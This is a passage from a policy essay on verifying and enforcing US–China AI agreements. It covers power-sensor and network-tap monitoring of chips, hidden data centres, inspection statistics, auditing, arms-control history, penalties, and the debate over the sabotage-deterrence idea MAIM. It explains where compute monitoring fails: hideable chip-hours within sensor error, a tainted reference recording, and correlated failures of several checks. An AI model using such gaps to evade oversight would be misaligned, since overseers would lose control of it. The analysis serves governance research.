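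Avellar and Grunewald think the US government could introduce this method in about a year. Scher and Thiergart, writing in 2024, put secure versions at least two years away. They have different adversaries in mind. Export officials mainly have to catch smugglers, but under a treaty the method would have to withstand governments that might spend billions of dollars to extract a chip's key and use it elsewhere. The method could therefore be good enough for export controls well before it is good enough for a treaty.

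### Checking what the chips are doing

A verifier can test a developer's account of its work by re-running samples. The developer saves its model at intervals during training. The verifier picks an interval at random, repeats that stretch of training on a secure computer, and checks whether it produces roughly the same model. A match shows that the declared work is genuine, but the chips may also have done other work.

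The verifier can look for undeclared work by adding up chip-hours. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the declared jobs needed 600,000, the other 120,000 should show up on *power sensors* as idle time. But with a measurement error of 5 percent, a developer could hide 36,000 chip-hours a month. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, that is about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, 13 times the level at which the MIRI draft treaty requires a report. Over eight months, the hidden total would exceed the draft's upper cap of 10^24. Baker and colleagues therefore think that sensors suit an agreement that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

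Sensors can also look for signs of training in the current a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work (answering users' requests or sitting idle). A program learned the patterns of permitted work and flagged anything different. On a test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

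This approach needs no examples of cheating. Two earlier tests from 2026, which Kimpson cites, used such examples, and their programs recognised training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy. But the programs did much worse on some kinds of disguised training that were not among the examples, and one program detected only 43 percent of one kind.

Kimpson's method has its own weak point: if the operator runs prohibited work while the verifier is making the reference recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. The experiment also used only one chip and a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the monitor. The false-alarm rate was low but might still be too high for practical use. If each chip in a data centre of 10,000 raised false alarms as often as this one did, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. That estimate rests on a single alarm, which is too little evidence for a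 reliable rate, but a working system would clearly have to combine readings from many chips before alerting inspectors.

*Network taps* record a sample of the data that chips exchange, so that a verifier can compare the sample with the declared work. Tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler gateway that logs everything entering or leaving a group of chips, but it exists only as a schematic design. The gateway would produce evidence about known chips, and someone else would still have to find undeclared chips and decide whether the recorded work was allowed.

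*Security features inside the chips* could in principle reveal the most, because a chip could sign a certificate stating which model, code and data it had used. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Owners often cannot fix a flaw in the hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

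### Looking for hidden chips

The smallest site that inspectors must be able to find depends on the cap they are enforcing. The table takes its site descriptions from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and adds a calculation of how soon each site could exceed two proposed caps, assuming the same speed per chip as before. The MIRI draft sets the cap at 10^24 operations, and two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review set it at 10^27.

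| H100s or equivalent | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 317 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant for the building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Satellites could help considerably in checking compliance with a cap of 10^27 but would leave large gaps under a cap of 10^24. The 10,000 figure comes from that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. A state that tries hard may also be able to hide a larger site.

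Sales records help show who owns the world's advanced AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Some of the others belong to known owners too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million may be unaccounted for. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, that number would at least stop growing.

People who work on a hidden project may also reveal it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make them harder to silence. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Both methods are cheap and available now, but a small, loyal team could defeat them, and such teams will become easier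 to form as AI takes over more of the work.

National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation. Their evidence is harder to use in a dispute, since an agency that explains how it knows something may lose the source.

### Deciding whether an alarm is real

Suppose inspectors check a site in three ways. Power sensors catch 50 percent of violations, serial-number checks 40 percent and staff interviews 30 percent. If the checks fail independently, a violation escapes all of them with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so together they catch 79 percent.

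Suppose the inspectors visit 100 sites every quarter, and 2 percent of their visits to honest sites end in a false alarm. If every site is honest, the 400 visits a year produce about 8 false alarms. If one site cheats, its four visits produce 4 × 0.79 = 3.16 true alarms on average, and the other sites produce about 8 false ones. Only about 28 percent of the alarms (3.16 of 11.16) are then true.

The 2 percent false-alarm rate is for all three checks combined. If each check had its own 2 percent rate, there would be about 23 false alarms a year, and only 12 percent of alarms would be correct. Adding a check can therefore make each alarm less informative.

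Nobody should impose sanctions based on evidence that is wrong 72 percent of the time. But a second, closer inspection can quickly improve that evidence. If it confirms 80 percent of the real violations and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false alarms, it leaves 2.53 true findings and 0.4 false ones a year. About 86 percent of confirmed findings are then correct. But the share of violations that inspectors catch and confirm on each visit falls from 79 to 63 percent.

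Baker and colleagues list responses that a verifier could use in turn: ask for an explanation, investigate the site, apply more intrusive checks, demand that the host pause the suspect chips, and impose a partial penalty. The parties should agree on this sequence beforehand. Otherwise the host may take a request for a closer look as an accusation, and if it refuses only to protect a secret, the verifier may assume it is cheating.

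The 79 percent figure also holds only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. A cheater who learns the inspection dates in advance, or has an accomplice on the inspection team, might defeat all three checks at once. The next table keeps the checks' individual success rates at 50, 40 and 30 percent and varies the chance of a shared failure.

| Chance of a shared failure | Violations caught per visit | Caught within a year if the failure persists |
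|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 71% | 80% |
| 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the serial-number checks and interviews add nothing to the sensors. Frequent visits hardly help either, because the inspectors keep making the same mistake. Drafters should therefore choose checks that a cheater would have to defeat in different ways. Staff interviews complement sensors, for example, because someone who helped tamper with a sensor may talk about it.

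### Evaluators and auditors inside companies

When the parties are companies, embedded evaluators and external auditors can do much of the checking. The *embedded evaluators* that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could test models before release, read internal records and ask engineers what they are working on. Such evaluators are more likely than auditors to notice something that no standard anticipated. An *external auditor* visits from time to time, compares the company's conduct with a written standard and reports the result. Auditors can apply the same standard to each company, which makes companies easier to compare.

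Evaluators depend on what the company lets them see. When METR examined the Hugging Face break-in, it had to work from incomplete activity logs. An evaluator in a company's San Francisco office may also not know about chips that a subsidiary rents abroad, so a commitment between companies still needs a registry of chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed scale with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", so for now audits are better at catching carelessness than organised deception.

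Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned environmental auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut their emissions. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditors.

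That body would first need qualified auditors. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government accredit private auditors to check chip exports, since its export agency has too few staff. No such system exists yet. Auditors who work for several developers will also learn each company's launch plans. To stay within competition law, the auditors should report only whether each company complied.

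Evaluators invited in by AI companies cannot by themselves verify compliance with an agreement between states. China has little reason to believe American evaluators invited in by American companies, and the United States would have as little reason to believe their Chinese counterparts.

### Why inspectors can stand in for technology

Remote verification only works if the verifier can trust the evidence without trusting the machine that sends it. An inspector in the building relies much less on the machine, because she can read a serial number, see that a camera covers the door, or check that a cable is unplugged. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification mainly because this kind of access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

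Inspectors can enforce limits on the connections between chips without seeing any code. They might allow fast links within groups of 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, and groups that train it together by the simplest method have to exchange roughly that much at every update. Over a link of 100 megabits per second, one update would take about 4.4 hours, and 10,000 updates would take five years. The same link could carry about three million word fragments a second, which is more than enough for answering users' questions. Developers can reduce the traffic by exchanging data less often or compressing it, so the limit needs a wide margin.

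If no method gives enough assurance, the parties can switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they stay off.

| Method | What it shows | What it cannot show | Readiness in late 2026 | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and shipping records | Who should have which chips | Whether the records are true | Usable | Purchases and ownership |
| Inspectors and cameras | That chips are present and connected as agreed | What code they run | Usable | Layout, equipment and anything else in view |
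| Timed replies from chips | Rough location | What the chips do | Near for export controls, doubtful against states | Rough location |
| Re-running samples | That declared work is genuine | Other work | Needs a computer both sides trust | Models and data, unless they stay sealed inside it |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Work that creates no traffic at the tap | Pilots | Traffic, unless the device filters it |
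| Power sensors | Unusual or excess activity | Small amounts of undeclared work | Laboratory tests | Patterns of activity |
| Security features in chips | The code, data and model used | Anything reliable, if someone breaks the security | Probably too weak against states | Little if secure, a great deal if not |
| Satellite images | Large sites | Small or well-hidden sites | Usable | Little that is not already visible |
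| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Violations by a small, loyal team | Usable | Whatever staff disclose |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Proof that others can check | Usable | Whatever spies find |

Uppsala University (2026) recommends continuous monitoring of computing as the main safeguard, with on-site inspections as a backup. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on inspections at first, because only the inspections are ready. The parties could afford the staff, since spending a week on each of the 400 visits in the earlier example, with six inspectors per visit, would take about 50 full-time inspectors. The bigger concern is that the inspectors might learn things the parties want to keep secret.

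### When thorough checks prevent an agreement

Rivals could save a great deal by agreeing not to arm against each other, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to the problem of monitoring. They argue that detecting cheating conflicts with protecting secrets in arms control generally, because information that shows compliance can also show where a state is weak and what to attack. Dual-use technology makes this conflict worse. If one side needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one.

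As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose inspectors may enter a share *m* of a state's facilities, and that *m* is also their chance of catching a violation. The state gains 10 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 20 if it is caught. Inspection deters cheating when 20*m* ≥ 10(1 − *m*), so inspectors need access to at least a third of the facilities. The agreement is worth 4 to the state, but openness exposes it to attack and theft, with an expected loss of 15*m*. The state will therefore allow access to at most 4/15 of the facilities, or about 27 percent, which is less than the third needed to deter cheating.

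If a new device halves what inspectors learn by accident, the expected loss falls to 7.5*m*, and the state can allow access to up to 53 percent of the facilities. Any level of access between 33 and 53 percent then works. If better sensors instead double both the chance of catching a violation and the loss from exposure, inspectors would need access to only 17 percent of the facilities, but the state would allow only 13 percent. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that improvements in monitoring from small satellites and AI do not always make arms control easier, because the same technology can improve espionage. A heavier penalty for cheating would also help, since it reduces the monitoring needed.

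### Treaties with inspectors and a treaty without them

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors destroyed much of Iraq's banned weaponry, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing them, and he had some reason to fear what they might learn. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and the following month newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspectors' work to eavesdrop on his government.

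The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how inspections can succeed. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under each other's supervision. American inspectors also spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, which still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. They could X-ray part of a missile's container to tell the two apart, but they could not roam the factory, so they learned little else.

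Inspections under the New START treaty of 2010 worked for similar reasons. The United States and Russia each counted the other's long-range weapons at declared bases, and neither could use what it learned to destroy the other's whole arsenal, because many of the weapons were on submarines at sea. But the inspections also depended on political relations. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

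States may also settle for a smaller agreement that they can check from a distance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about how inspections would work. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect without inspectors, and continued testing underground.

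The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

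Members later tried to add inspections. In 1993 a group of experts identified 21 possible measures, according to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol failed in 2001, after the United States objected that inspections could expose its biological defences and companies' trade secrets without reliably catching cheats. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's institute for disarmament research, says verification returned to the agenda only in 2022. Members were still discussing the wording in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026).

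This history fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well, but it doesn't prove that a lack of inspections caused the Soviet violations. Biological weapons are unusually hard to inspect for, because a small laboratory can make both them and vaccines. The convention also has 190 members, by SIPRI's count, so states will sign an agreement that nobody can check. They sign more readily when they don't much want the weapon, and the United States had already ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. A promise to stop training frontier models would require its parties to give up far more, and they would have stronger reasons to insist on checks.

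Inspectors can count the chips in an AI data centre much as they counted Soviet missiles. Unlike a missile, though, a model could be stolen during an inspection by someone who copied its weights. As the Uppsala researchers point out, inspectors may also have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than establishing whether a banned substance is present. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) cautions that states will probably accept only less costly checks on AI than on nuclear weapons while they consider AI a lower priority.

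### Whether new technology eases the trade-off

*Confidential computing* is a security feature that lets two parties combine secret information without showing it to each other. A developer supplies its encrypted model and an inspector supplies encrypted test questions. Only a program that both have examined, running on particular hardware, can decrypt them. The program runs the test, and the hardware signs the result. An article in Lawfare argues that such methods would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without giving away their secrets.

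Tests can reveal very little information. If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", 1,000 tests a day would release 1,000 bits. A model of one trillion bytes contains eight trillion bits, so copying it this way would take about 22 million years. A short secret, such as a useful training method, could leak much sooner, so the developer would also want to know what kinds of tests the program could run.

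Britain's AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The three had little reason to attack one another's hardware, as rival governments might. If the chips came from an American company, the Chinese government would also have to trust that the designers had not built in a backdoor.

*Tamper-evident hardware* makes it hard to open or alter a device without leaving traces. It usually relies on seals, special enclosures and cameras that someone has to inspect regularly. Combined with guards, it could ease the trade-off even if the chips are imperfect. Baker and colleagues describe a computer centre that both sides secure. The inspecting side supplies and operates the machines, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the building and checks everything that leaves it, so it knows its models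 stay inside.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published by MIRI, takes a similar approach. Engineers could add the proposed system to existing chips, in principle with parts already on sale, and confidential data would never leave the site. Guards and inspectors would check that the devices were wired correctly, so they would not have to examine the inside of every chip. The system was still being designed when the paper was written.

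A few groups began building such systems in 2026. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, reports that it is building a pilot on a rack of H200 chips that uses network taps and re-runs samples of the work. A start-up called Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team controls the test plan and tries to defeat the checks. The team is supposed to publish failures as well as successes. Amodo's account gives no results from either project, and both builders have an incentive to be optimistic. Kimpson's experiment has published results, but it covered only one chip.

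The technology may ease the trade-off, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so against a determined government. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort. That seems plausible for the engineering, but trust in the devices could take longer. A government that had no part in designing a sensor will probably suspect that it is used for spying, and very few people in China are working on these devices. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the field everywhere as tiny and short of funds, and says a community working on verification for AI treaties is "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China.

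The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar suspicion by trying out monitoring equipment together. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and a month later Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. In 1990 both countries ratified a treaty limiting underground tests. They had signed it in 1974 but had not agreed how to check compliance. An equivalent for AI could start with American sensors on a rack of chips in Hangzhou and Chinese sensors on one in Virginia. Each rack would run only work that its owner was willing to reveal.

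## Making violations costly

Inspections deter cheating only if a party that fails one can expect to lose by it. Suppose a party would gain 10 by cheating undetected, compared with keeping its word. With probability *p* the others catch it, and then it forfeits the gain and suffers a loss *L*. Cheating pays on average when 10(1 − *p*) is greater than *pL*, so to deter it the parties need

*L* > 10(1 − *p*)/*p*.

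If a hidden data centre has a 30 percent chance of discovery, a cheater must stand to lose more than about 23 to be deterred. If the chance is 79 percent, as with the three combined checks described earlier, a loss of less than 3 is enough.

Few parties would sign an agreement that saved money on inspectors by threatening ruinous penalties, because honest parties would sometimes be penalized by mistake. In the earlier example of 100 inspected sites, a second, closer inspection still wrongly confirmed an average of 0.4 violations a year. If one honest party owned all the sites, it would lose an average of 1.2 a year with a penalty of 3 for each finding, and 9.2 a year with a penalty of 23.

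### Where the condition breaks down

The formula assumes that a cheater loses its gain if caught. In AI, the cheater may keep the gain, because nobody can make researchers forget a better training method, and a state won't give up a military lead. In that case, the penalty has to exceed 10/*p*.

| Chance of catching the cheater | Loss needed if it forfeits the gain | Loss needed if it keeps the gain |
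|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 79% | 2.7 | 12.7 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 10.5 |

The figure in the last column never falls below 10, however good the inspectors are. A violation is much easier to deal with if it is caught before the violator benefits, which is another reason to limit chips and training runs instead of waiting for a dangerous model to appear.

Punishment can also hurt the punisher, so a cheater may expect the others not to go through with it. If they catch 79 percent of violations but punish only half of those, the chance of punishment is 39.5 percent, and the loss needed to deter cheating rises from 2.7 to 15.3. A cheater who expects this has as little reason to comply as one who expects certain punishment if caught but half the chance of being caught.

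A party that expects to win everything is the hardest to deter. If the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 10, the loss has to exceed 266 even at a 79 percent chance of detection, and a winner with overwhelming power may refuse to pay. The risk of catastrophe can still deter states, because a catastrophe would ruin the winner along with everyone else. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equally matched states hold back if they think losing control would be bad enough. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, therefore goes too far in arguing that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, since everyone shares the risk but only the winner gets the prize. The argument is much stronger for a government that is sure it will win and can control what it builds. Fines would hardly affect such a government, so the others would have to stop the project itself.

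### The instruments compared

The ratings in this table are judgements, and most would change with the parties involved.

| Instrument | Speed | Cost to the user | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming the race | Weeks to months | High, since the shared danger returns | High if the user fears falling behind |
| Stopping chip sales | Immediate for new chips, but delivered ones keep working | Lost sales, and a customer that builds its own supply | Medium |
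| Cutting off rented cloud computing | Hours | Lost rent | High where the host government agrees |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Months to years | High between large economies | Low against a superpower |
| Domestic law with fines | Often years | Low, unless it weakens a national champion | High for small breaches, doubtful for large ones |
| Forfeited deposits | Days, if a neutral holder decides | None after the breach | High, if neither side controls the holder |
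| Force | Hours, or months if covert | Possibly war | Low between nuclear powers, except where survival seems at stake |

Parties can punish a violation by *resuming the race*, which needs no court or coalition. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a party that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in the first round, but once its rival races too, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating therefore leaves the party worse off if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, that threshold rises to 58 percent. Fudenberg and Koh confirm that the threat of future racing can sustain pacing under fairly general assumptions about profits. Barrett pointed out that in a larger pact, the punishment also hurts the members who impose it.

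Sanctions take time because governments have to agree on them after the violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank that opposes regulating AI through agreements with Beijing, claims that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and then uses its power to prevent other countries from enforcing them. Even if this is not true in general, the possibility is a reason not to make an AI agreement depend on a long dispute procedure.

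Drafters can shorten the delay by settling the sanctions in advance. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let a single participant trigger the return of UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the next month, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. But a participant still had to be willing to start the procedure, and by the time these three did, the United States had been out of the deal for seven years and Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limit.

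*Fines* work on companies because companies care about money, but legislators rarely set them with a race in mind. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, so a developer with revenue of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion. If breaking a training limit raised the value of a trillion-dollar company by only 1 percent, the company would gain $10 billion. With a 79 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $2.7 billion to deter the violation, even if a company that was caught also lost the gain. Power to suspend the company's training runs would be a stronger and faster deterrent. However, a government that wants its own developer to win may not use either penalty.

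*Deposits* avoid much of this reluctance because the cheater has already paid. The four developers in the earlier worked example could each place $3 billion with a neutral bank, which would release a developer's deposit to the other three if the evaluators found that it had breached the agreement. The evaluators would need protection from the three companies that would gain from such a finding. States have used deposits too. Under the 1981 agreement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis, Iran put $1 billion into a security account for American claims and promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. Iran later stopped topping it up, but claimants still had the money already in the account.

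### Chip controls as leverage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation attacks, in which they illicitly train their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic competes with these developers, and its claim is hard to test because it could credit the controls if Chinese models fell behind and blame loopholes if they kept up. Still, Chinese developers do depend on American chips, since they would not go to such lengths to obtain chips they didn't need.

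To deter cheating, however, a penalty has to take away something that a compliant party keeps. Suppose access to the best American chips is worth 12 to China. If Washington withholds them regardless of what China does, China loses nothing extra by cheating. If Washington sells them for as long as China complies, China stands to lose 12, enough to deter a gain of 10 whenever the chance of detection is above about 45 percent. The existing restrictions are therefore mainly something to trade, and they become a penalty only after Washington relaxes them.

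Relaxing export controls on chips is risky, because China could stockpile chips and then break the agreement. Small, regular deliveries would limit the stockpile. Washington could also rent out chips in data centres outside China. The operator could switch off these chips the same day, though Beijing would hesitate to run important services on machines that a rival could turn off.

Using the controls to put pressure on China can backfire. Each new restriction gives China another reason to build up its own chip supply, and China can also retaliate. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The next month Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, weapons and chip-making equipment. After Trump met Xi in South Korea, both governments suspended these measures for a year.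 Each had found that the other could hurt it, which may be why both backed down.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes the underlying bargaining problem. Washington may reject an agreement that gives China time and access to catch up, while Beijing would see one that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Penalties cannot resolve this conflict, so the two governments would first have to settle how large a lead, if any, the agreement protects.

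### Deterrence by sabotage

Most proposals treat force as a last resort, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts with the threat of it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

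Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it expects rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, they would move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. The targeted state could back down at each rung of this "escalation ladder".

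Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the idea as a prediction that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that governments prepare for this situation and make it stable, for example by telling each other what would provoke an attack.

Four assumptions support it, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend against critics.

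1. **Motive.** A state with sole access to superintelligence might be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Russia, for instance, would take no comfort from an American promise to use it peacefully.
2. **Sight.** Rivals can see the project coming. Security at most AI companies is lax, and spying on foreign technology is already part of an intelligence agency's job.
3. **Time.** The likeliest route to a decisive lead is an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from there to superintelligence at months to years, long enough to intervene.
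4. **Vulnerability.** Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and the chip supply chain is fragile. A state that protected all of this would fall behind while it did so.

MAIM would work only if security stayed within a narrow range. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), projects need enough protection to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but rival states must still be able to see the projects' progress and sabotage them. A developer that improves its defences after a theft could therefore weaken the deterrent.

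### What the critics dispute

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds the red line, an intelligence recursion, to be the weakest part. Intervening at that point would be late, and the recursion may have no clear beginning. AI already helps researchers, and its share of the work can grow so gradually that a rival could never say when the line was crossed. A model trained to write better software will also be better at AI research, whatever its developer intended.

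Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. That is weak evidence, because countries have had other reasons to leave the grid alone in peacetime. A blackout is also sudden and obvious, unlike a slow increase in the share of research that AI does.

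The critics also doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. MIRI adds that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspection rights, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but MAIM depends on visibility in a way that other responses do not. A government can strengthen its own defences without knowing much about a rival's laboratory, but it needs that knowledge to time a sabotage attack.

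Even a well-timed attack might only cause delay. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. If an attack disabled 11 percent of a data centre's chips, a ten-month training run would take about 11.2 months. Developers also save copies of their models at intervals during training, so they can resume from one made before the damage. In the war games that MIRI's author has attended, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either, though he calls this a limited sample.

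The threat of sabotage is an unreliable deterrent if sabotage itself is unreliable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make a related point that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops or is successfully attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose the project would be worth 100 and has a 20 percent chance of surviving sabotage. Stopping yields 0, while continuing yields 20 on average, minus any other losses it brings. The state therefore continues unless those losses exceed 20.

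Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state might continue its project, but argue that MAIM would still help. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, its rivals could steer it away from the riskiest methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These effects could be valuable, but MAIM would then only slow a race, not guarantee against one. To raise the cost above 20, rivals would probably need to threaten something besides the project. MIRI expects that they would then move from blocking the project towards punishing the country, which is more likely to lead to war.

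Delaney also disputes the motive, as does Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they doubt that either power could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an unassailable one. Wildeford and Delaney also object that a victim might not know who had attacked it, or might not reliably retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply convincingly that nuclear deterrence needs retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM the attack comes first, and a saboteur can wreck a project without anyone knowing who did it.

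The danger of escalation remains. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence because it would slow both sides, but warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a weaker state such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

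Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, a case that shows a further drawback. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors the following month, so outsiders knew less about what remained. An attack on an AI project could likewise leave the attacker with less information just when it most needed to know whether the attack had worked.

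States can also use threats to try to win the race. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that in September 2026 the think tank CNAS suggested such strikes to stop China from being first to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work. If Washington threatened China this way while continuing to develop the technology itself, Beijing would gain no safety by stopping. It would do better to scatter and protect its data centres and prepare similar strikes.

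### Plan A's version

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. One term of the agreement, which the group calls mutually assured compute destruction, adapts the threat of sabotage.

The world keeps building chips during a pause, so if the agreement collapses, the parties can race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they had when they signed. To address this, Plan A would have each side give the other the means to disable or destroy the data centres it builds after signing. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the parties could build in third countries, with American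 data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone. If the agreement failed, the new chips would be disabled or destroyed, and both countries would be left with roughly the computing power they had at signing.

The new data centres thus act as a deposit. Suppose each side has 1 unit of computing power at signing and 10 some years later. Breaking the agreement is more tempting with 10 units than with 1, but a party that breaks it then loses the 9 units added since signing. A fixed fine would not increase as the temptation grew.

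A party that cheated would keep some of what it gained. Its researchers would still know whatever they had learned, and it might have hidden some chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the plan, says the group behind the plan expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group also estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

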